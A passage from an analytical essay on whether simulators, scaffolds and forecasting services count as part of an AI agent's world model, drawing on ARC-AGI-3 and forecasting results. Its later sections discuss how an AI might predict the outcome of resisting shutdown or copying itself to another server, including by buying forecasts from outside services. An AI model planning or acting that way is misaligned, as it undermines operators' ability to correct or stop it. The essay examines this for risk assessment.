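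The formula also makes the boundary depend on how fast the network is. Counting only the store's own 110-millisecond delay, f is about 1 when a reasoning step takes one second, about 10 when it takes ten seconds, and 0.1 when better hardware shortens it to a tenth of a second. With a faster chip, the store would therefore stop counting as part of the agent's mind, even if the agent used it for the same purposes. Khan and Lipizzi accept this consequence because they think working memory has always depended on the thinker's speed.

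Clark and Chalmers considered a similar proposal and rejected it. They imagine Lucy, whose memory works normally but is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. Retrieval may be less efficient for her, but they argue that she still believes the museum is on 53rd Street if she can recall the address without a struggle. Khan and Lipizzi can reply that they are describing working memory, not belief, and that they classify Otto's slow notebook as long-term memory. But both kinds of memory could belong to an agent, so the difference in speed between them doesn't separate the agent from its tools.

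They also say that speed isn't enough. Their test agents saved up to 17 facts in a very fast store but read it only once per run, and missed facts that it contained. Speed isn't necessary for planning either. An agent might wait an hour for a simulation of a chemical process, then choose a temperature based on the result. With r at one second and c at an hour, f is about 0.00003, yet the simulation determines the agent's choice. For simulators, whether the agent uses the prediction matters more than how quickly it arrives.

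### Where would the boundary stop?

If tools can be part of a mind, it may be hard to say what isn't. Clark and Chalmers note that removing an outside component from a coupled system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. But the m0r0 agent needed an interpreter, which needed an operating system, a processor and a power station, and removing the power station would lower the agent's competence too.

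The parity principle excludes the power station, because generating electricity wouldn't count as thinking even if it happened in somebody's head. Adams and Aizawa would point out that this works only if we already know what counts as thinking. But we can identify a world model without a full theory of thinking, by checking whether something predicts the results of actions, as a simulator does and a power station doesn't. The interpreter and the processor help compute the prediction, but they needn't count as extra models. They are part of what runs the model, much as blood vessels are part of what keeps a brain running.

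The target environment is a more serious problem. Clark and Chalmers write that rearranging Scrabble tiles to look for words is part of thought, not part of action. This is plausible because the tiles are private and easy to move back. But if an AI agent changed settings on a live server to see what happens, the same claim would count those changes as thought, even though they have real effects. If we also counted the server as part of the agent's mind, we couldn't distinguish planning from acting, so we need the separation test whatever we decide about minds.

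Shared tools are a less serious problem for the view that a simulator can be part of an agent. If a thousand agents use one simulation service and it is part of each of them, their boundaries overlap. Clark and Chalmers accept a similar overlap for couples who rely on each other's memories. The overlap makes agents harder to count, but it doesn't make any single agent's boundary unlimited.

### Planning with a model that isn't part of the planner

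Carlsmith asks only that a system plan "on the basis of" models of the world. Philosophers can agree that an engineer who tests a bridge in simulation software does this, even if they disagree about whether the software is part of her mind. In Rupert's embedded account, an inner system manages the use of outside materials, which also describes a network that calls a simulator, compares the outcomes and chooses an action. Clark and Chalmers would count the simulator as part of the agent, and Adams and Aizawa would not, but the agent meets Carlsmith's condition either way, provided that the predictions affect its choice.

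Whether a tool counts as part of the agent can matter when the tool returns a plan instead of a prediction. Suppose an agent sends a puzzle to a paid service, receives the instruction "press right five times" and follows it without considering any alternative. Carlsmith's planners both make and execute plans. Here the service makes the plan and the agent executes it, so the agent is a planner only if the service is part of it. An evaluator can still assess the two as one system that makes and executes plans, without deciding whether they form a single mind, since Carlsmith's definition doesn't require the parts of a planner to share one.

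## How much of the predicting do the tools do in tested agents?

To measure how much of the predicting the tools do, researchers would have to run the same network with and without a simulator, change nothing else, and trace each prediction to its source. Experiments so far have done only parts of this. Most of them use the ARC-AGI-3 games, and their results depend on how ARC Prize scores those games.

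### The ARC-AGI-3 score

The official score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level that the agent completes, it is

100 × (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115

Here a is the number of actions the agent took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median number of actions among people playing the game for the first time. A level the agent doesn't complete scores 0. The game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 2 counts twice as much as level 1, level 3 counts three times as much, and so on. It can't exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

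Suppose a game has three levels. The agent matches the baseline on level 1, takes twice as many actions as the baseline on level 2, and never finishes level 3. Its level scores are 100, 25 and 0, so its game score is (1 × 100 + 2 × 25 + 3 × 0) / 6 = 25.

The score counts only actions in the real game, not simulated moves or reasoning. A high score is therefore evidence that something in the agent predicts well, but not evidence of which part makes the predictions.

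ARC Prize's official evaluation also stops an agent that uses more than five times the human baseline on a level (Wu 2026, *Kepler*). A level finished at that limit earns only 4 points, so the limit lowers scores mainly by keeping the agent from reaching later levels, which count for more. Many of the results below come from researchers' own runs on the 25 public games with looser limits, so they aren't comparable with the official leaderboard.

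### Requiring the agent to keep a simulator

In a study from July 2026, Rodionov tested whether it helps to require an agent to maintain a simulator. He built four versions of one agent around Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Each version has all the requirements of the ones above it in this list:

- Text: the agent keeps a written description of the game's rules.
- Code: it also keeps a simulator and a planning program, in whatever form it likes.
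- Simplification: the scaffold also prompts it regularly to replace special cases in its programs with general rules.
- Verification: it also has to fit its programs to a fixed template and run supplied checks, which replay every past attempt and compare each predicted grid with the recorded one, cell by cell.

Each version played all 25 public games with both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, once at each of two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the network reasons before it acts. The table gives the average scores from these 400 playthroughs.

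| Network and effort | Text | Code | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The network and its effort setting affected the score more than the version did. The average score across the four versions rose from 34.4 in the top row to 72.5 in the bottom row, while the best and worst versions within a row differed by 5 to 14 points.

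Requiring agents to keep a simulator lowered the score in three of the four rows and raised it by 4 points in the other. Rodionov suggests that writing one took effort away from solving the game. The verification version scored highest in every row, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version. Its agents also started with templates and helper programs that the others lacked, so the checks may not explain all of its advantage.

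With only one playthrough per game, luck can explain some of these gaps. At extra high effort with GPT-5.5, the verification agent got stuck on a game called r11l and scored 4.8, while the text agent scored 90.6. If the verification agent had matched that score, its average over the 25 games would have been 3.4 points higher, which is more than its lead over the text agent.

The design also can't show how much of the predicting Python did, because all four versions could run it. The text agents didn't have to maintain a simulator, but they could write a small one, use it for a single plan and throw it away. The scaffold didn't check how any program contributed to the moves, so a text agent's score of 72.5 could come from a network that traced routes in its own reasoning or from dozens of throwaway simulators. The study does show that an agent can do about as well without a permanent simulator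 as with one.

Rodionov then updated the scaffold for the text and verification versions and ran both with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer OpenAI network. At extra high effort, the text agent scored 92.3 and finished 178 of the 183 levels, while the verification agent scored 99.0 and finished all of them. At maximum effort, both finished every level, and the text agent scored 96.0 to the verification agent's 98.8. The text agent took 10,111 actions in all, compared with 7,758 for the verification agent and 17,135 for the human baseline, but it used less than a third as many price-weighted tokens as the verification agent.

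These results are also less reliable because OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol after the games became public, so its training data may have included material about them. Rodionov hid the names of the games and the benchmark from the agent, but he acknowledges that a network could still recognise a game from its appearance.

Rodionov's first agent, from a paper in May 2026, combined a simulator, simplification, replay checks and a program for carrying out plans. He reported an average score of 58.1 with GPT-5.5 at high effort, finishing 15 of the 25 games, and 41.3 with GPT-5.4, finishing 8. His later text agent scored 58.9 with the same GPT-5.5 setting. Technical failures cut short several of the earlier playthroughs, so the comparison isn't controlled, but it is another sign that the extra components contributed less than he had expected. He also writes that a simulator may do harm, because an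 agent that builds a wrong one early may keep refining it and planning with it instead of considering other explanations.

### What agents do with their own simulators

Fox and colleagues compared coding agents with and without a searchable log of past moves, which they call PRO-LONG. The log raised scores by 18.0 points on average, and by 15.7 to 21.0 points for each of the three networks tested. The agents without the log could also write and run Python, so the gain came from better records, not from access to an interpreter. With GPT-5.5, Python made up 60.6% of tool calls with the log and 40.8% without it. These percentages don't measure prediction, since an agent can also use Python to search the log or read the board. Fox and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 increasingly powerful ways of using code, and its score rose steadily. That test doesn't measure prediction either, because better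 code tools help an agent search its log as well as simulate moves.

In another test, they cleared the agent's workspace after every call, which would delete any simulator it had saved there. GPT-5.5 with the log lost only 0.5 points, while GPT-5.5 without it lost about four. The agent with the log must have either rewritten its programs when it needed them or managed without them. This fits Rodionov's finding that agents don't need a permanent simulator, but it doesn't show how often they used a temporary one.

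Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, recorded how accurate an agent's simulator was and how often the agent followed its advice. They ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the 25 public games in four setups. All four gave the playing agent the same records and let it analyse them in Python. In two, a second agent wrote the simulator.

| Who writes and repairs the simulator | Score | Correct predictions of the next frame | Recommended moves | Recommendations the agent followed exactly |
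|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 79.1 | – | – | – |
| The playing agent, if it chooses to | 85.4 | 13.9% | 29 | 25 |
| A second agent, when the playing agent asks | 88.5 | 16.2% | 68 | 35 |
| A second agent, whenever a check fails | 83.1 | 88.1% | 970 | 552 |

The simulators helped, but the only clear difference was the on-request arrangement's 9.4-point lead over no simulator (95% interval 4.0 to 15.8). The intervals for the other differences that Lehmann and colleagues report all include zero. These intervals reflect variation between games but not between runs, because each arrangement played each game once.

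The arrangement with the most accurate simulator did not get the best score, partly because the accuracy test was strict. A prediction counted as wrong if even one cell that the simulator gave a value for was wrong, so a simulator that tracked the player perfectly could still fail because of a counter at the edge of the screen. The automatic repairs also used up resources, and a repair was wasted when the check had failed for a reason that didn't matter to the next move. Five of those games ended because the agent reached its limit on calls to the network.

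In the on-request arrangement, the playing agent exactly followed a recommendation in only 35 of its 10,354 moves, or about 0.3%. This probably understates the simulator's influence, because the agent could also run searches in the simulator itself, and building a simulator may have clarified the rules. But another measurement also suggests that the network did most of the planning. The simulator correctly predicted level completion for only 20% of the moves that completed a level. A search for a winning state can't find a win that the simulator doesn't predict, so in most levels the network must have worked out the goal, or at least the last step, without the simulator's help.

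Newer networks used the advice differently. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100 with the same scaffold and the on-request arrangement, but GPT-5.6 Sol relied much more on the second agent's advice. It followed 634 of 644 recommendations, which accounted for about 8% of its 7,766 moves. Opus 5 followed 109 of 129, which accounted for under 2% of its 6,641 moves.

Wu tried to measure directly how much a scaffold adds, using one called Kepler. In Kepler, the agent writes a simulator, tests it against past moves and plans with it. With Opus 5, it scored 100 on the public games. The control was meant to be the same network without Kepler, but the control agents rebuilt the missing scaffold, and files they could still read on the computer made the comparison invalid. Wu therefore can't say how much of the score was due to Kepler. In his set-up, a program plays the final scored attempt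 from a list of moves the agent has already worked out, and the network is involved only if something goes wrong. The score of 100 therefore measures how well that solution runs and is little evidence of how the agent found it.

### Giving agents an accurate simulator

In most of these comparisons, every agent could run Python and so could simulate moves. Fox and colleagues restricted code use in one test, but this also limited how the agents could search the log. Qian and colleagues isolated the simulator's effect by running the same agent with and without one as an optional tool. They tested nine networks from 2024 and 2025 that accept images as well as text. For four game, navigation and robot-arm tasks, the simulator was a clone of the environment, so its predictions were correct. The table shows how often each network called the clone at least once, and the network's average success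 rate.

| Network | Used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.5% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18.1% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.1% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 20.8% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.1% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2% | 40% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1% | 37% | 33% |

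Qian and colleagues summarise the harm as a fall of up to 5%, but Llama 4 Maverick's average fell by 8 points. Only the two GPT-5 networks improved on average, and by no more than 2 points. Some changes on individual tasks were larger. On FrozenLake, the grid-crossing game, GPT-5 rose from 77% to 89%, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B fell from 61% to 45%.

The study's finding that some agents ran a simulation in fewer than 1% of cases comes mostly from a different part of the study, in which the networks answered questions about pictures and could use a video generator to simulate a scene. Five of the nine networks used the generator for under 1% of the questions, and GPT-5 never used it. Accuracy hardly changed, which is unsurprising given how rarely the networks used the generator. With the accurate clone, rates that low occurred only on individual tasks, such as navigation for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

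Qian and colleagues also found that agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received. Some repeated the same simulations without making progress, and others used the simulator only to confirm a guess they had already made. Performance dropped further when the researchers instructed agents to simulate before every action, but simulated moves counted as steps, so these agents also had about half as many steps left for acting. Agents that made more simulator calls succeeded less often, though this may be partly because agents use the simulator more on harder problems.

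Correct predictions from a simulator therefore helped these networks little, and most of their success came from what they could work out or see for themselves. However, the network had to choose each move to test, and the agent could ask the simulator about only one move at a time. The agents had no search program like the one in m0r0, which could try thousands of moves without consulting the network. Even with a perfect simulator, GPT-5 solved only 14% of the levels of Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. A search program connected to the same simulator would probably have done much better on small levels. The study shows that these networks made poor use of a simulator by themselves, not that simulators add little to an agent.

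### Playing without code

The opposite test is to see how well the network plays without tools. ARC Prize's Standard harness shows the network the game and lets it carry forward notes of its choosing, but provides no code interpreter. In this set-up, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4%.

Those scores were low partly because the scaffold discarded the network's earlier reasoning and its oldest messages. With OpenAI's memory changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

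Several groups have tested GPT-5.6 Sol on those 25 games at maximum effort, so we can roughly compare scaffolds with and without code.

| Scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol | Can the agent run code? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC Prize's Standard harness | No | 13.3 |
| The same games with reasoning kept and old material summarised | No | 38.3 |
| Rodionov's text version | Yes | 96.0 |
| Wu's Kepler | Yes | 96.0 |
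| Rodionov's verification version | Yes | 98.8 |
| Lehmann and colleagues' on-request arrangement | Yes | 100.0 |

The gap of almost 58 points between the best score without code and the lowest score with it is the strongest evidence that this network relied heavily on its tools. The evidence is not conclusive, because the scaffolds with code also gave the agent files for notes, different prompts and different move limits. Rodionov didn't test his text version with only the interpreter removed, which would have been a cleaner comparison. An interpreter can also help an agent read the board or count objects, neither of which is prediction.

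GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, did far better without code. In ARC Prize's tests on the semi-private games, it scored 62.7% in the Standard harness at maximum effort and 17.5% to 59.3% at lower settings. The Provider Adapter harness keeps private reasoning and summarises long conversations but adds no simulator. With that harness, the model scored 96.7% to 99.9% across all settings.

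TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different scaffolds. On the same scaffold, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", the Provider Adapter raised Astra's score from 35.2% to 96.7%. If that setting does switch off private reasoning, the adapter had little reasoning to preserve, and most of the improvement must have come from keeping and summarising the conversation.

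At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. An agent that found routes by trying moves in the real game would use far more actions. Astra had no program to trace routes, so the network must have done most of the predicting itself.

Astra's notes from the Standard harness partly show how it did this. ARC Prize describes a compact notation that the network made up as it played. In one game it recorded the situation as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", giving the turn, the player's position and whether the player was carrying anything. In another it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a sequence of changes to coloured mechanisms. Other notes recorded rules and the positions of controls. The scaffold stored these notes, so part of the world model was outside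 the network, but they could not be run as code. To predict the result of a move, the network had to read the notes and work it out.

In Fox and colleagues' scaffold, which let Astra execute code, Astra chose to write simulators although it could nearly always win without them. ARC Prize gives no score for these runs, so they don't show how much the simulators helped, but they are evidence that an agent may use a simulator without needing one.

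In ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1*, a competition that closed in June 2026, agents played games that nobody outside ARC Prize could see in advance. The winning entry ran Qwen 3.6 27B, a small open network, and had it write and execute Python. The second and third entries used a different small network, Gemma 4 31B, which looked at pictures of the board and named its next moves without writing code. Because the networks differed, the ranking can't isolate the effect of the code. The winning team reported that their hand-built tools made the agent worse and that it did better when it could improvise. They attributed their gains to the use of images and to better networks.

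### The same network in other scaffolds

Researchers have also compared scaffolds on tasks other than games. GAIA is a set of questions that an assistant answers by searching the web, reading files and calculating. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026), whose design and predictions were fixed in advance, compares three scaffolds across five networks from three companies. One scaffold alternates reasoning with tool calls, one divides the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and one makes a full plan before carrying it out. Changing only the scaffold moved the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 by as much as 28 points on the harder questions.

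The study's prediction that more capable networks would depend less on their scaffold was wrong. Of Anthropic's networks, the most capable gained the most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions. Astra did much worse in a scaffold that managed its memory badly, so its other results don't show that scaffolds stop mattering once a network is good enough.

*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) covers public results on SWE-bench, a test in which agents repair real software. The best and worst scaffolds for the same network typically differed by 15.6 points, compared with 12.0 points between the best and worst networks in the same scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 problems across nine scaffolds. Some of this variation is noise or unrecorded change, since one team submitted the same scaffold with the same network three times and solved 198, 277 and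 314 problems.

The analysis also models each score as the sum of a scaffold effect and a network effect, and this model explains 98.9% of the variation. That is weak evidence that the two contributions are easy to separate. Fitting the model means estimating 16 separate numbers for the 10 scaffolds and 7 networks from only 20 scores, so a close fit is almost guaranteed.

Smaller tests can also exaggerate the effect. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that changing one scaffold setting shifted GPT-4o's success rate by 26.7 percentage points on customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. The published rates all fit a test of 15 tasks, in which case the shift was four tasks.

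These scaffolds differed in their prompts, tools and order of work, but not in whether the agent had a simulator. Many of the tool calls in such tasks are look-ups. The results are good evidence that a benchmark score depends on both the network and the scaffold, which is why the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists each pairing separately. They provide very little evidence about which part of the agent makes the predictions.

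*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that anyone could divide the credit exactly between the network and the scaffold. It examines agents on CORE-Bench, where they try to reproduce published research results by running the original code. With the same network, agents in OpenAI's Codex scaffold repaired the existing code directly 82% of the time, while agents in the CORE-Agent scaffold did so 49% of the time and more often rewrote it. On the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches, direct repairs succeeded 96% of the time and rewrites 68%. The scaffold influenced which approach the agent took, and the network affected how well the agent carried it out, so the value of each depended on the other.

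## Can tools supply a model of people, institutions and power?

The simulators that coding agents wrote for ARC-AGI-3 cover small games with fixed rules. Carlsmith worries about systems that have strategic awareness as well as the ability to plan, so the models they plan with must cover people and power in the real world.

### Two questions about power

Carlsmith says a strategically aware system's models should let it answer questions such as what extra computing power would lead to, and how things would turn out if it tried to keep people from switching it off. The system should answer them about as well as humans can, and it should use the same models when it makes plans. He adds that strategic awareness comes in degrees.

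AlphaGo fails the test because it models only Go positions, which don't include the computer it runs on or the engineers who could switch it off. Carlsmith thinks self-driving cars fail too. He describes their route planning as relying on a "fairly impoverished model of the world", and their predictions of nearby traffic aren't broad enough either. A language model could also fail by having a good model of power but never using it to plan.

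The program that the m0r0 agent wrote fails for the same reason as AlphaGo. It has variables for blocks, walls and switches but none for people or computers, so no search through it can reach a state in which somebody turns the agent off. Correcting its rules wouldn't change that.

Ordinary code can answer part of the question about computing power. If a search takes ten hours on one machine and can be split evenly between machines, code can calculate that it would take about an hour on ten. But whether anyone would notice the nine extra machines, and what they would do about it, depends on people, as does almost everything in the question about being turned off.

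Nobody has a program that predicts how people and institutions will react as reliably as code for the rules of chess predicts the board after a move. An agent can check a program that models a game against its log of moves, but it would have few recorded cases for checking one that models its own operators. It also couldn't resist a shutdown 25 times to see how often that worked, because the operators would respond to the first attempt. That leaves training, web search, and simulations of people run on language models as possible sources for a model of power.

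### How search-based forecasters work

AI forecasting systems provide the best evidence on search. They estimate the probability of events in politics, business and other fields, usually after reading the news. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe one built at the investment firm Bridgewater:

1. Ten agents research the question independently. Each decides what to search for and uses earlier results to choose its next query.
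2. Each agent's network writes out its reasoning and gives a probability.
3. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements between the ten and runs further searches to settle them. If it is highly confident in its new forecast, the system uses that, and otherwise it uses the average.
4. A formula multiplies the log odds of the result by √3, which turns a 60% forecast into about 67%. This corrects for the tendency of language models to hedge towards 50%.

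Researchers usually grade such forecasts with the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### Accuracy with and without search

Alur and colleagues tested their system with and without search on ForecastBench, a widely used set of forecasting questions, and on live prediction markets, where people bet on future events. *Hindcast* (2026) replays past markets to nine networks, with and without retrieval from an archive. *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) replays three months of news in date order and has agents forecast 330 events. In one run, GPT-5.5 could search only the articles available on the first day.

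| Test | Measure | Without search or fresh news | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, ForecastBench | Brier score | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| Alur and colleagues, the 76 ForecastBench questions from markets | Brier score | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Alur and colleagues, 64 live markets | Brier score | 0.361 | 0.100 |
| *Hindcast*, Qwen3-32B (the largest gain) | Brier score | 0.234 | 0.179 |
| Goel and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | Correct answers | 17.9% | 24.8% |

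Search helped in every row, and it helped eight of the nine networks in *Hindcast*. But it cut Alur and colleagues' Brier scores by amounts ranging from 7% on ForecastBench to 72% on the live markets, where the system without search did worse than answering 50% to everything. Those 64 markets all closed within 11 days of the forecast, so their outcomes probably depended heavily on news that the network couldn't have seen in training. People's general reaction to an AI system that resists being turned off should depend much less on last week's news, so search would probably improve strategic awareness less than it improved forecasts on the live markets.

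Earlier studies had found no benefit from search. Alur and colleagues attribute this partly to rigid search methods, whose steps the researchers fixed in advance, and partly to prompts that included the current market price. A price summarises a lot of news, and giving it to a network without search closed about 42% of the gap between no search and full search.

The price is itself a prediction made by people. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous writer, looked at the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August 2026. None of those with enough finished market questions reliably beat the price it was given, after allowing for the number of tests. Alur and colleagues' system did better than the price on the 76 market questions, but worse on a harder set of 1,610. When a forecaster sees the price, some of its accuracy therefore comes from a human crowd.

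### What the network does with the results

An agent that searches still has to turn the text it finds into a prediction. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent that keeps a short written summary of its evidence and a probability. The agent's network rewrites both after each search.

One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one of five runs, the agent raised its forecast to 65% after reading about President Trump's order to rename the Gulf of Mexico. The forecast stayed there through seven steps of inconclusive searching, then dropped to 28% in the final answer. No new page caused the drop. Murphy attributes it to the network combining two facts it had already found, that the site's maps looked old and that they were fixed images someone would have to edit by hand. The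 other four runs didn't make this connection, and the average forecast across all five was 57%. The site didn't make the change in time.

Murphy also tested whether a formula could update its forecasts. A network rated each search result from 0 to 10 for how typical it would be if the event were going to happen, and again for if it weren't. A program then added up the logarithms of the ratios between the two ratings, with a weight to avoid counting similar evidence twice. The methods were compared on 80 questions with the same evidence, using a scale where 100 is perfect and always answering 50% scores 50. The starting forecasts scored 63.1, the best version of the formula scored 65.7, and the agent whose network gave updated probabilities directly scored 70.4. The formula therefore achieved about a third of the agent's improvement, even though Murphy had chosen the weight on the same questions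 and a network still supplied the ratings.

Search also helps less when nobody has written about the question. In *Hindcast*, retrieval raised accuracy by a median of 14 percentage points on markets the archive covered well, but made little difference on those it didn't cover. An agent could find plenty of general writing about shutting down AI systems, but probably nothing about what its own operators would do.

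### The 2026 Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The contest, run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, had hundreds of entrants that season. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner was a bot that Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built in less than 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars' worth of computing and data. The bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them. Other AI systems came second and fifth.

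One question in the cup was whether an American state or an EU country would restrict the building of data centres, so these systems can already forecast some decisions that matter to AI. But the cup scored only how close each forecast was and for how long, so the win doesn't show how much search contributed to Liang's result.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared the ten best bots in a separate Metaculus tournament with ten professional forecasters. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

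The tournaments give mixed evidence about whether the network or the scaffold matters more. In spring 2026, Metaculus found that using GPT-5.4 was the strongest marker of a bot's success, although the effect wasn't significant. The best single-prompt bot came 18th out of 173, whereas one came 2nd out of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. After surveying 39 developers from the autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus concluded that scaffold choices matter much more once everyone uses a leading network.

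### Questions that begin with "if I"

Carlsmith's two questions are about the results of the system's own actions, while most forecasting questions are about events the forecaster can't affect. A good score on Goel and colleagues' forecasting test is therefore only indirect evidence of strategic awareness. They chose forecasting partly because the agents can't change the events. If agents could, the researchers would need accurate simulations of worlds that never happened.

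Conditional forecasts are closer to what Carlsmith has in mind. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of how a Democratic election win would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested such questions about a year before that article, AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts told Astral Codex Ten that they expected gradual improvement, but thought AI systems were still worse than the best human forecasters at these questions. They wouldn't guess how the systems compared with the average smart person.

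Carlsmith's test requires roughly that comparison, which remains unresolved even for conditions that don't involve the AI system itself. Another difficulty is that the cup's questions resolve within about four months, whereas keeping power can take years. A forecaster at the startup Mantic told Hindustan Times that over such periods human judgement still has an edge, although nobody has been able to test this rigorously.

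### Simulated people

An agent could also use a language model to simulate how the people involved would react. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then had a language model use the transcripts to answer survey questions as each person. The simulations matched about 69% of people's answers on a long-running US social survey. People matched their own answers about 81% of the time when asked again two weeks later, so the simulations were 85% as accurate as people were at repeating their own answers. Simulations given only basic facts such as age and sex reached 71% on that measure. Most of the accuracy therefore came from what the model had already learned about people in general, and the interviews added the rest.

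Later tests were less encouraging. Peng and colleagues (2025) compared real people with simulated versions of them in 19 studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2 between their answers. The simulated people also varied less than the real ones. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri and colleagues (2026) call simulated users unreliable proxies for human users in tests of agents.

Even an accurate simulation of survey answers wouldn't show what an organisation would do, because that depends on who talks to whom and who has the authority to act. Groups of simulated people may also agree too easily. Goel and colleagues ran three copies of one network, showed them only their combined forecast, and told them in their prompts that the grading rewarded distinct forecasts. The copies still moved towards agreement. They weren't playing different people, so this is only weak evidence about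 how a simulated company would behave.

### Buying the answer from another AI system

In a narrow domain with known rules, a program can supply the whole world model, so an agent can meet the planning condition with predictions that its network didn't make. The evidence on forecasting and simulated people suggests that strategic awareness depends more on the network. Tools supply facts, prices and interview transcripts, but a network does most of the predicting of what people would do.

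However, that network doesn't have to be the agent's own, which is the strongest reason to doubt that strategic awareness depends mainly on the network being assessed. Hindustan Times reports that the startup FutureSearch sells a forecast for a few dollars and delivers it in ten minutes, and according to Astral Codex Ten, several such companies offer conditional forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch whether the rate of common colds would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, the service had sent out several agents to do research, and it answered 7% with a list of reasons. An agent with a weak network could ask such a service how a company's staff would respond if an AI system copied itself to another server, and use the answer to plan. Carlsmith notes a related possibility, that specialised systems might show planning and strategic awareness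 in combination.

Better research might also make up for weak judgement. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the startup Preseen, argues that people often use judgement because proper analysis would take too long, but AI systems are fast enough to do it. For one question, Preseen's agent read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes an agent that first builds a quantitative model of an event, then searches for the numbers it needs. On 37 events, this took about half as many searches as gathering information first, and its baseline forecasts had a Brier score of 0.080, compared with 0.088 (lower is better). With so few events, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. The network also still has to select what goes into the model.

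A weak agent that gets its forecasts from an outside service would still need to realise that it should ask about a shutdown, and to describe its own situation accurately enough to get a useful answer. A scaffold could remove much of that difficulty by sending every plan to the service with a standard question about how people would react. None of these tests paired a weak network with a strong forecaster, so nobody knows how much strategic awareness the combination would have.

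## Which part should a risk assessment credit with the world model?

An assessor who finds that an agent plans with a world model must record what the finding applies to. The main candidates are the network, the scaffold with its tools, the composite system, and the network as it would perform in the best scaffold anyone could feasibly build. The choice matters because it could affect whether a company holds back the network, withdraws a tool or restricts a single product.

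These are easier to compare using a hypothetical agent that orders fresh food for a shop. Each evening, the agent tries several orders in a simulator built by the company's engineers. Given the current stock and a proposed order, the simulator returns the expected stock on each of the next seven days. The agent then places the order with the best predicted result. An evaluator tests the agent over 100 weeks, counting a week as a success if the shop neither runs out of anything nor throws food away. The agent succeeds in 90 weeks with the simulator and 40 without it.

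### Four ways to assign the credit

The best argument for crediting the network with the world model is that the network is the part people release, copy and regulate. A company trains it once and puts the same weights into many products, so one assessment can cover them all. If the company publishes the weights, nobody can recall them. Governments can also restrict networks directly. In June 2026 the US government used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's networks, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for all customers to comply. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) discusses this episode. Anthropic understood that the government acted because of a way round the safeguards that essentially consisted of asking a network to read a codebase and fix its flaws. That finding concerned a network,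 a prompt and a task in combination, but the restriction applied only to the networks.

The scaffold has a different advantage, which is that people can inspect and remove it. Engineers can open the shop's simulator, correct a rule about how long milk keeps, or delete the whole program. They can't yet edit a network's weights nearly as precisely. Zhou and colleagues describe a general movement of abilities from the weights into "persistent, inspectable, and reusable external structures". They focus more on reliability than on risk, but an assessor could use their description to argue that an ability belongs to the structure that supplies it.

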